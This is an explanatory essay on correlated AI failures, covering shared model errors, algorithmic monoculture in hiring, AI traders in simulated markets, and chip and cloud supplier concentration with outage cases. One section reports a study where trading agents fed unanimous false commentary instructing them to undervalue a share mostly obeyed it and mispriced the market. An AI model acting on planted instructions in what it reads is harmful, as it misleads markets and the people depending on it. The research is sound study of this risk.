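Two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model is right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. If their errors are independent among questions of the same difficulty, both models will be wrong on about 15% of all questions. If their errors were independent across all questions, that figure would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

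Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of errors and the others 15% each, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time, not far below the 60% on Helm.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard answers. Garg had also worked on the earlier study. They used item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. They also treated every answer option as an item to account for tempting wrong answers. Most of the excess correlation on Helm then disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. On HuggingFace, the excess correlation shrank but did not disappear.

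This correction can remove too much, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models miss a question because the same fact was missing from their training text, the method just counts the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, they found hardly any correlation. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

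They left the question open for Helm. For HuggingFace, they concluded that some of the similarity is real, because models clustered by developer and family, and differences in skill between subjects did not explain the clusters. They recommend choosing a baseline on theoretical grounds and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

This dispute has limited importance for someone who relies on two models. A hospital deciding whether one can back up the other needs to know how often both fail on the same question, which is 15% of the time in the example above, whatever the reason. The reason does matter for choosing a remedy. If a case is hard for every system, replacing one model with another won't help, but if both models lack the same information, replacing one with a model trained on different data might.

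### Do the errors reach people?

Human review is a weaker check if reviewers have absorbed the models' mistakes. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, using 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to the same questions, and all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. This is better evidence of a shared bias than the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of independent parts, that correlation makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, but it exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so forecasters' errors are correlated partly because they share the same outcome. If half the events happened and two people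 wrote down unrelated numbers that averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between their errors would be 0.86.

Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from people learning the truth as events unfolded. This is weak evidence that the models didn't influence people. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were much less accurate.

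Even before ChatGPT was released, the forecasters' biases across five subject areas resembled those of the models. Spiro infers that the models picked up existing human biases from their training text. Five subject areas are too few to establish this, but if Spiro is right, a human reviewer who has never used AI may still share some of its errors.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

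*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared system that is more accurate than what people used before isn't always worth its shared errors, even when nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both.

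Suppose there are three applicants, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking that applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

If both firms use their own evaluators, the first to choose hires the outstanding applicant 60% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm compares her with one ordinary applicant and prefers her 70% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires her is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. If both firms use the algorithm, they work from the same list and miss her whenever she is last, so the chance is 85%.

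The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over going first and second.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance instead of 44%, because the second firm has lost the benefit of an independent opinion, which was worth more than the gain in accuracy.

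Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, a somewhat more accurate algorithm can have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. These conditions hold in some standard models of ranking and fail in others, and in one of these models sharing makes no difference. If the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, everyone gains from sharing it.

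The losses in their numerical examples are small. In one, the firms' hires are about 4% worse, and in another, with three firms, average quality falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there.

### The defense of monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the usual complaint about shared hiring algorithms, that anyone rejected by one firm will be rejected everywhere, overlooks the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, however many algorithms the firms use. With a shared ranking, the first firm takes the top applicant, the next takes the runner-up, and so on. Sharing an algorithm changes who misses out but not how many people do. More people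 would miss out if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but then the number of jobs would also differ between shared and separate algorithms.

The ten might all belong to one social group. A shared algorithm with an extreme bias could cause this, but so could many algorithms without extreme biases, because someone every firm ranks second can lose each job to a different person. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that either system can be riskier, depending on what one assumes about the algorithms. They add that bias is easier to find and correct when there is only one algorithm.

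A shared algorithm would not necessarily exclude the same people every year, since a decent one takes account of new qualifications and recent work. Using several algorithms can also leave the same person out repeatedly. If two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the applicants A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job. B is still left out if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

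Critics also worry about applicants' control over their own prospects. When all firms use the same algorithm, applicants have only one to game, although they can also game a firm's own algorithm. When firms use different algorithms, each extra application gives an applicant another chance, which favors people who have the time and money to apply widely. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, when firms ranked people at random, applicants who applied to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who applied to one. When all the firms used the same language model, they were only about twice as likely.

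The same simulation shows why the number of jobs matters. When each of 20 firms used a different language model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% would have got none. But when each firm had one job to fill and applicants could choose among offers, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if all the firms shared a single model. The firms did worse, because they hired fewer of the best people.

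Hedden and Raghavan take this loss of information more seriously. Separate evaluators have more information between them than one does. They propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgments of many. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms came close behind, and firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worst.

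The objection they find most compelling is about learning over time. If a shared algorithm underrates someone at first, nobody hires that person or discovers the mistake. If firms used different algorithms, one of them might have hired the person and found out. In their simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms beat an ordinary shared one. An ensemble produced better hires than either and learned roughly as much as the separate algorithms. They admit that building one may be impractical, because someone would have to collect every firm's private information and reproduce its methods.

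### When there is no fixed number of failures

The argument about jobs works because a job that one applicant misses out on goes to another. Hedden and Raghavan note that film awards are different, since every jury can honor the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

In diagnosis, missing one patient's tumor doesn't harm other patients. Suppose every hospital's AI system misses 5% of a certain kind of tumor. If each patient gets one reading, 5% of these tumors go unnoticed on average, whether or not the hospitals share a system. A second reading by a system whose errors are independent would cut this to 0.25%, but an identical copy would miss the same 5%. Hospitals that share a system may also fail to notice the problem, because none of them has better results for the others to compare with their own.

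The argument for ensembles applies better to medicine. A shared ensemble would give every patient the benefit of visiting several hospitals. As with majority votes among separately written programs, correlated errors would shrink this benefit, but the ensemble could still be better than any of its members.

Control of infrastructure is a harder case because the number of simultaneous failures matters, as it did with the hospitals' shared records service. Suppose ten neighboring water utilities use separate AI controllers, each with an independent 1% chance of mishandling a severe storm. If harm grows with the square of the number of utilities affected, a single controller for all ten would have to be about one-ninth as likely to mishandle the storm to keep expected harm the same. An ensemble might be that reliable, but only if its members seldom make the same mistake.

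### What a second model adds

A second model from another company is useful when the first is unavailable, even if the two make the same mistakes. How well it protects against wrong answers depends on what causes them.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. Some errors come from chance in the training process, such as random starting values. If half of all training runs on the same data get a certain person wrong, ten runs will all get that person wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

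Other errors come from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual kind of experience. A random dataset of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. With 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. If the group is missing, ten models trained on the dataset can all reject the same qualified people and still be very accurate overall. Cohen and colleagues proved that in cases like this, no training method can make up for the missing data. Their proof covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, but language models that learn from the same text could plausibly have the same problem.

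Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents working together may reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus. It is safer to have each model answer before it sees the others' answers.

A hospital choosing a second scribe could run both scribes on several thousand recorded visits with carefully checked notes and count the mistakes they share. It should include extra rare conditions and unusual patients, since a random sample would contain too few of them to reveal a shared weakness. Once both scribes are in use, staff can review every note where the two disagree about something important, because at least one must be wrong. Staff also need to check some of the notes where the two agree, since disagreements won't reveal the mistakes that both make.

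## AI traders in a simulated market

In a financial market, each trader's decision changes the situation the others face. When a fund sells a stock, the price falls, and every other fund that owns it loses money and may have to sell too. A mistake that many traders make can therefore grow as they respond to one another.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered record losses. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold equal amounts of borrowed shares rated as expensive, so that gains and losses from general market moves would cancel out. On the first two days of losses, the US stock market rose.

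Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing stocks and sold the best. Its typical daily swing was about 0.5%, but it lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday.

Real funds lost more because they traded with borrowed money. The strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007 as competition grew. By 2007, a fund needed positions worth nearly nine times its capital to match what positions worth twice its capital had earned in 1998. With positions worth eight times its capital, the simulated strategy lost a little over a quarter of that capital in three days.

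Borrowing also forces funds to trade at bad moments. Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions, and loses $10 million. With $90 million of capital it can support only $720 million of positions at the same ratio, so it has to close $80 million. Those trades move prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then have to close positions too.

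Khandani and Lo suspect that the losses began when at least one large fund liquidated in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage debt. Other funds held similar positions because they had searched the same historical data for patterns, often with the same commercial risk software. Friday's rebound supports this explanation, since prices probably wouldn't have recovered so fast if the companies' prospects had changed. A fund with positions worth eight times its capital would have lost less than 2% if it held them all week, but about 14% if it closed half of them on Thursday evening.

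The evidence was indirect, and the two economists called their explanation tentative. In a later study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used factors and transactions data to trace the trouble to a short burst of selling on August 1 and a longer one on August 6. They also inferred that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had temporarily pulled back starting on August 8, which thinned the market when many funds needed to trade.

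### Do more capable models trade alike?

The funds of 2007 each wrote their own programs but still made the same bets. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would also make the same bets as one another. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that differed in the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

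Any sensible trader should buy a share worth $120 when it trades at $100, so it is not concerning if the models agree on that. The researchers used a regression to remove the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value. They then measured how closely the remaining trading matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

More capable pairs of models had more closely correlated remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by an exam in general knowledge and reasoning or by people's votes for one model's answer over another's. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

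The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more and more models would reduce it only to 0.010. The variance formula therefore gives an average correlation between models of just under a half, so averaging many of these models reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

The result on capability is weaker than it would be with 21 independent pairs, because each model appears in six of them. The two measures of capability also rank some models differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano ranks second from the bottom on the exam and third from the top in the votes, on a list that has eight models rather than seven.

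There is even less evidence on the effect of sharing a provider. The eight listed models include two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider. Kim and colleagues, however, studied hundreds of models and found that those from the same company agreed more. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation between errors of 0.68 for agents running the same model and 0.40 for agents running different ones. At those correlations, ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters if they run the same model and only about 2.2 if they run different ones.

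The remainder is not all error, either. Two models that understand an analyst's good news will both buy more, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder can include well-reasoned responses. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which lowers their correlation with any other model even if they share the same biases. Still, the studies of exam questions found that agreement rises with accuracy, so it is plausible that correlation rises with capability here too.

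### Sound information and false information

The researchers next built a market for a single share. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were AI agents that all used the same model. The others were noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The AI agents received recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the share's true value. After each round the price changed as follows:

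Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + δ × (shares bought − shares sold)/N

Here N is the number of traders and δ is how strongly the price responds to their orders. A thin market has a high δ.

As AI agents replaced noise traders, the average gap between the price and the true value fell steadily. When all the traders were AI agents, the gap was smallest for the model that traded on it most aggressively. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded most cautiously and left the largest gap.

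In a second test, every agent also received eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version, the commentary was generic and mixed. In the other, all eight pieces claimed the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure.

| Model | Pricing error with sound information, all traders AI | Orders in the right direction, mixed commentary | Orders in the right direction, false commentary |
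|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash* | $1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2.10 | 100% | 42% |

*The Flash Lite version in the first test.

With the false commentary, the pricing error grew as the share of AI agents rose. When all traders were AI agents, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Most of Sonnet's orders pushed the price away from the true value.

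Normally, a trader who pushes the price of a share too low creates a bargain for others, and their purchases bring it back up. Here all the traders misjudged the share's value in the same way. If a share is worth $120 and all the traders think it is worth about $95, they sell at any price above $95, and nobody bids the price up toward $120.

### How far the experiment reaches

The commentary contained instructions for the agents, so the second test mainly measures whether they obey unanimous false advice. It can't show that they are more gullible than people, because the noise traders in the comparison didn't read the commentary and couldn't be misled by it. Hansen and Lee (2025) used AI agents to repeat a classic experiment on herding. The agents relied more on their private information and herded less than the human professionals in the original.

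The study's scenarios compared different models, but each simulated market contained only one, so its agents would have traded alike even if different companies' models had nothing in common. The researchers did not test whether a market with a mixture of highly capable models does worse than one with a mixture of weaker models. They ran each market only five times with sound information and three times with the commentary.

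A real market has many assets, and its traders have different information and plans. Some traders would check the company's accounts and profit by buying at $95. Exchanges can also halt trading. These differences would limit the error, but others could make it worse. Unlike the funds of 2007, the simulated agents had no lenders who could force them to sell, and the market maker never withdrew. The true value was also fixed in advance, whereas a real company may find it harder to borrow after its share price falls.

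Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, did mix models. Each of their markets had 15 agents, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and the researchers varied only the wording of a company announcement. When a layoff announcement included an explanation instead of just the facts, Mistral agents' share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Across 30 markets, orders went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

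In another event, about a company issuing new shares, the wording again changed which models traded, but their responses offset one another, so the balance barely moved. Li and Bandyopadhyay then tested six new events, adding one favorable and one unfavorable comment to the same facts. This shifted an average of 21% of the orders from one family to another, and 14% when they repeated the test with different wording. In three of the six events, the wording affected which families gained orders. These were small models in an artificial market, but the result suggests that in a market with three kinds of model, only one kind may trade when a particular story breaks.

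### Shared signals in a thin market

A short calculation shows why similar decisions and a thin market are worse together. Suppose that whenever the price falls by $1, traders sell k million shares, and that each million shares sold lowers the price by a further δ dollars. A first fall of $1 then causes a second of kδ, a third of (kδ)², and so on. If kδ is below 1, the total fall is

1/(1 − kδ)

If kδ is 0.5, the price falls by $2. If market makers then pull back and each sale moves the price 60% further, kδ becomes 0.8 and the price falls by $5. k rises when more traders act on the same signal, and δ rises when the market thins. More traders acting on the same signal can also thin the market, because market makers lose money when everyone sells to them at once, which gives them a reason to withdraw.

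Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, derive a multiplier of the same form, 1/(1 − r), with

r = φρβ/λ′

In this formula, φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the correlation of their signals, β is how strongly a mistaken price feeds back into the asset's true value, and λ′ is how far an order moves the price. The estimates are 0.70 for φ, 0.60 for ρ, 0.28 for β, and between 0.15 and 0.35 for r, which makes extreme losses 18–54% larger.

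That range deserves little weight. In the model, λ′ falls as more institutions adopt AI, and Meng and Chen describe this as the market losing depth. But a smaller price impact normally means a deeper market. The formula divides by λ′, so the danger grows as orders move prices less, the reverse of what happened in August 2007.

Meng and Chen's data are also indirect. Large US investment managers' portfolios became slightly more alike after 2016, with average similarity rising from 0.089 to 0.100 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Meng and Chen call their evidence that AI caused this suggestive. The holdings data are quarterly, so they can't show traders herding within a day, and the paper's intraday figures for crashes come from its model. The estimate of β may also include ordinary learning by investors. The argument that shared signals and thin markets reinforce each other is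 sound, but nobody has measured how much AI adds to this effect.

### What regulators know about banks' reliance on AI

Regulators have little data on whether banks' AI systems act alike. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) is based partly on a survey with 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Most respondents collected some data on the use of AI, but only a few looked for signs that it was making institutions trade alike. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none more often.

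The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, found little evidence that such correlations had affected markets, but this is only mildly reassuring because few authorities were looking. It is more reassuring that financial institutions apparently made limited use of generative AI for critical functions at the time, although they depended on outside companies for most of what they did use. There was already some sign that investors shared a reliance on ChatGPT, as Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that its outages were associated with trading volume, return volatility, and the gap between buying and selling prices.

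The board suggests that authorities count how many institutions use each popular model and source of training data. This would reveal heavy concentration, but Li and Bandyopadhyay's results show that an even mix of models doesn't guarantee an even mix of orders.

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects the concentration to grow. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he predicts that most institutions will run the same few models on data from the same few vendors. Models that a bank can download and run itself only partly solve this problem, because their developers train them on much the same data. Supervisors will probably use the same models too, although the Bank of Korea runs its own platform on a domestic one. If a model overlooks a risk, the banks and their supervisor may all miss it, and their agreement will seem to confirm the model's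 assessment.

Danielsson is mainly concerned with the choice each bank faces when a shock hits. The bank should hold on or even buy if the shock is mild, but sell before the others do if a crisis is coming. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura lost $2.87 billion.

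Banks' treasury departments, which manage their cash and funding, are already among the largest users of AI in banking, according to Danielsson. An AI system that predicts a shock will be mild can steady the market by staying in it. One that predicts a crisis will sell at once, so a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Central banks respond at human speed, and a system that predicts their help will come too late has more reason to sell.

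Suppose ten banks each use a system that mistakes a mild shock for a crisis 5% of the time, and each bank sells when its system does so. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five banks sell at once is less than one in 10,000, and the others can usually buy. If all ten run the same system on the same data, they all sell 5% of the time and none is left to buy. The other 95% of the time, they all stay in the market and help calm it.

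Danielsson's account is a forecast and doesn't measure how banks' systems behave. Supervisors could measure this in a simulation by feeding several banks' systems the same false report and counting how many sell. They could then repeat the test without market makers to see whether the first sales set off more.

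## The few suppliers behind AI chips and cloud services

Ten banks could buy AI models from ten different companies and still lose them all at once if those companies rent computers in the same building. Every AI service depends on a long chain of suppliers, and some of the links furthest from the user consist of only one or two companies.

### From an answer back to a lithography machine

When a doctor asks Claude to shorten a discharge letter, the request goes to a data center, often one run by a cloud provider. Accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, compute the answer. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside each accelerator feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant joined the memory to the accelerator with wiring too fine for an ordinary circuit board. A chip factory made the accelerator, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from a lithography machine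 to print the chip's finest patterns.

| Layer | Main suppliers | If the largest one stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI, developers of downloadable models | Users could switch quickly if their software allows it |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Prepared customers could move; the rest would need weeks |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Other designs exist, but software needs adapting |
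| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two others, with little capacity to spare |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, then ASE, Amkor and Intel | Partial replacement over a year or more |
| Chip factory | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | No substitute at this scale for years |
| EUV lithography | ASML | No substitute |

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes chips that other companies design. It earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took about 60% of spending on cloud infrastructure that year.

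Market share is only a rough guide to dependence, because customers can leave even a dominant supplier if its rivals have spare capacity. In 2026, those rivals had little. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told journalists in June that demand had outstripped what the company could supply and that restrictions were "everywhere". TSMC was short of chipmaking equipment because the equipment makers were themselves short of components. With so little spare capacity, customers of even a small supplier would have no other supplier to switch to if it failed.

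Several suppliers in the chain also depend on the same manufacturer, as in the diamond-shaped supply networks behind car paint. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it runs Claude on three kinds of accelerator, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. This protects Claude against a flaw in one design or a dispute with one seller, but not against a halt in production at TSMC, which makes all three.

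### Why there are so few

A new company would have to spend tens of billions of dollars before selling its first advanced chip. Suppose a leading factory costs $20 billion and stays competitive for five years, or $4 billion a year. If it processes 400,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a year, the factory cost is $10,000 per wafer. If four companies each built such a factory to share the same demand, that cost would rise to $40,000 per wafer.

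Practice also matters, because a single speck can ruin a chip. If flaws fall at random, with an average of D per square centimeter, the share of chips with an area of A that have no flaw is

e^(−DA)

A large accelerator has an area of about 8 square centimeters. At 0.2 flaws per square centimeter, only 20% of such chips have no flaws, and halving the flaw rate to 0.1 raises that share to 45%. For a phone chip of 1 square centimeter, the same improvement raises the share only from 82% to 90%. Makers can sell many flawed accelerators with the damaged parts switched off, so the difference in sellable chips is smaller. Still, a factory that has processed many wafers and traced their flaws has a large advantage in making the large chips that AI needs.

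Suppliers then gather around the leader. Wei said companies such as Hon Hai, Asustek and Wistron are part of what makes Taiwan hard to copy. TSMC's South Korean competitor aimed to catch up within ten years, which he called "a pipe dream" because it had set the same goal twenty years earlier. A chief executive has an interest in saying this, but TSMC's continued lead supports him. Being close together lets these companies solve problems in an afternoon, but it also exposes them to the same earthquakes and risk of a blockade.

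### What the Arizona factories change

TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020, planning to spend $12 billion and process 20,000 wafers a month from 2024. Volume production started at the end of 2024. In March 2025 the company expanded the plan to $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research center. It expected about 30% of its most advanced capacity to be in Arizona once the sites were finished.

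Even then, losing Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. The loss would be larger if another stage of production lagged behind. If Arizona made 30% of the world's accelerators but could package only 10%, only 10% would reach customers. In October 2025 the first Arizona factory produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The Arizona factories also need ASML's machines, as the Taiwanese ones do.

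Backup factories outside Taiwan cost money every year, whether or not they are needed. TSMC has told investors it expects its factories abroad to lower its gross margin by two to four percentage points. Suppose a chip costs 20% more to make in Arizona and 30% of chips are made there, so that the average cost rises by 6%. Suppose also that each year brings a 2% chance of losing Taiwan's output for twelve months. Averaged over all years, the chips Arizona makes during such outages equal 0.02 × 30%, or 0.6%, of a normal year's output. Those chips would have to be worth ten times their usual cost to justify the 6% increase.

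This is more plausible than it sounds. By Elliott and Jackson's figures, products that contain integrated circuits are worth about ten times as much as the circuits themselves. If the stoppage lasted three years, a little over three times the usual cost would be enough. But TSMC, like the brake-valve company that needed a second steel supplier, has too little reason to pay for this protection on its own.

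### Losing new chips and losing service

If TSMC's factories stopped tomorrow, the accelerators already in data centers would keep working. Suppose new chips normally add 6% to the world's AI capacity each month, while 1% of installed chips fail or are retired.

| Months after production stops | Capacity with normal production | Capacity without new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 99 |
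| 3 | 116 | 97 |
| 6 | 134 | 94 |
| 12 | 180 | 89 |

Nobody would lose service in the first week. The decline would be slower at first than the table suggests, because packaging plants and server makers would still have chips in stock. Companies could also write more efficient software and drop their least valuable uses. After a year, though, companies would have about half the capacity they had planned for, and rebuilding an advanced factory takes several years.

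When a cloud region or a model provider fails, its users lose all service within seconds, and the outage usually lasts a few hours. Much less computing is lost in total than in a long halt in chip production. If a quarter of the world's AI capacity disappeared for 15 hours, the loss would be less than 1% of the computing lost in the six-month halt in the example above. But software and rationing can't help on such short notice, so users can rely only on capacity that is already running elsewhere and has room for them.

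Providers have not always had room to absorb new customers. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August 2025, according to InfoQ. A halt in chip production would also affect a provider sooner if it had no spare capacity.

### A database and a list of bots

On the night of October 19, 2025, a database called DynamoDB failed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. The failure was in northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as AWS's most popular region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains the database's entry in DNS, the internet's address book.

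One program regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, kept in separate locations for resilience, put the plans into effect. That night one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was the newest, but by the time it applied the plan to DynamoDB, another copy had applied a much newer one, which the slow copy overwrote. The copy that had applied the newer plan then deleted the old plan, now in use, as part of clearing out outdated plans. This left the database with no address, and none of the three copies could restore it. Perrow's complaint about redundancy fits this case well, because a single copy could not have collided with another.

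Engineers restored the address after about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half. AWS's system for managing its physical servers had lost contact with many of them while the database was down. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, the attempts took so long that they timed out, and more attempts piled up behind them. The engineers had no established procedure for this and had to hold back new work and restart machines. A backlog of network settings then built up, and some new servers went into service before their settings arrived. This caused automatic health checks to fail, which took working equipment out of service.

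Servers that customers had started before the outage kept running throughout. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies, although updates lagged. But for about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because a defect made the software look up user groups in Virginia. The company's support center switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account system then locked out legitimate customers.

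AWS lists which parts of its cloud were affected but doesn't name AI companies. The AI search service Perplexity went down that morning, and its chief executive blamed AWS.

Four weeks later, an outage hit Cloudflare, a different kind of supplier, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors and screens out attacks. Its chief executive wrote on the company's blog that a change to database permissions had filled a file used for recognizing bots with duplicate entries, pushing it past a limit of 200 entries (Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Software across the network stopped working when it loaded the file. The trouble began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and service was back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) later put the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes.

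Cloudflare was making the permissions change gradually, but that limits the damage only when a fault stays within the part of the system already changed. In this case, the database produced a new file every five minutes, and each file went to the whole network. At first the files were good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced them, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack.

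Many visitors to ChatGPT and Claude got error pages that day. The failure was in the network between users and the models, so more AI chips would not have helped. Only customers who were already logged in to Cloudflare could change their settings, because the login page relied on Cloudflare's own test for telling people from bots, which was also down. On December 5 the network failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications behind it. Cloudflare called its plan for limiting such failures "Fail Small".

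### The morning of September 3, 2026

Model providers have outages fairly often, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all to be down at once. The table combines the companies' statements reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) with Anthropic's status updates reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Times are Pacific.

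| Service | Disruption | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | First notice at 6:26 a.m., over by 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About three and a half hours for some services | An outage at a data center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error in the first period |

After Claude and Grok failed, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic, which makes Claude, was already renting Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that the rent was $1.25 billion a month and, citing Bloomberg, that SpaceX had struggled to connect the building to its other data centers. The rental made efficient use of a building that SpaceX could not use well, but it also made two competitors' services depend on one operator. The two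 failures likely had a common cause, but Anthropic did not say which infrastructure had failed, and Xinhua found no public confirmation.

The evidence for including ChatGPT is weaker. ITPro says users on X suggested that people switched to ChatGPT when the other two failed and overloaded it. The timing fits, since Claude's trouble began more than an hour earlier. A routing error is a different fault from an overload, though a surge of traffic might have exposed it. It could also be a coincidence. If OpenAI has two such disruptions a month at random times, the chance that one starts in a given three-hour window is a little under 1%, and somewhat higher in working hours, when engineers make most of their changes.

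Whatever the cause, customers with two providers still had trouble that morning. Duke University offers its staff and students both OpenAI's models and Claude. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a log from the university's technology office, shows that the office confirmed a problem with OpenAI's services and then added, at 8:29 a.m. Pacific time, that Claude was having problems too.

### Does the backup share a supplier?

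A second model provider is the cheapest protection against an outage, and software can switch to it automatically. Before paying for one, a hospital should ask both companies where their models run, who carries their traffic and who handles their logins. A hospital that chose Grok as its backup for Claude would be buying from a company that also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, Claude's developer. The answers can also change, as they did when the Colossus 1 data center became a shared supplier in May 2026. ITPro lists Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft among Anthropic's other infrastructure suppliers.

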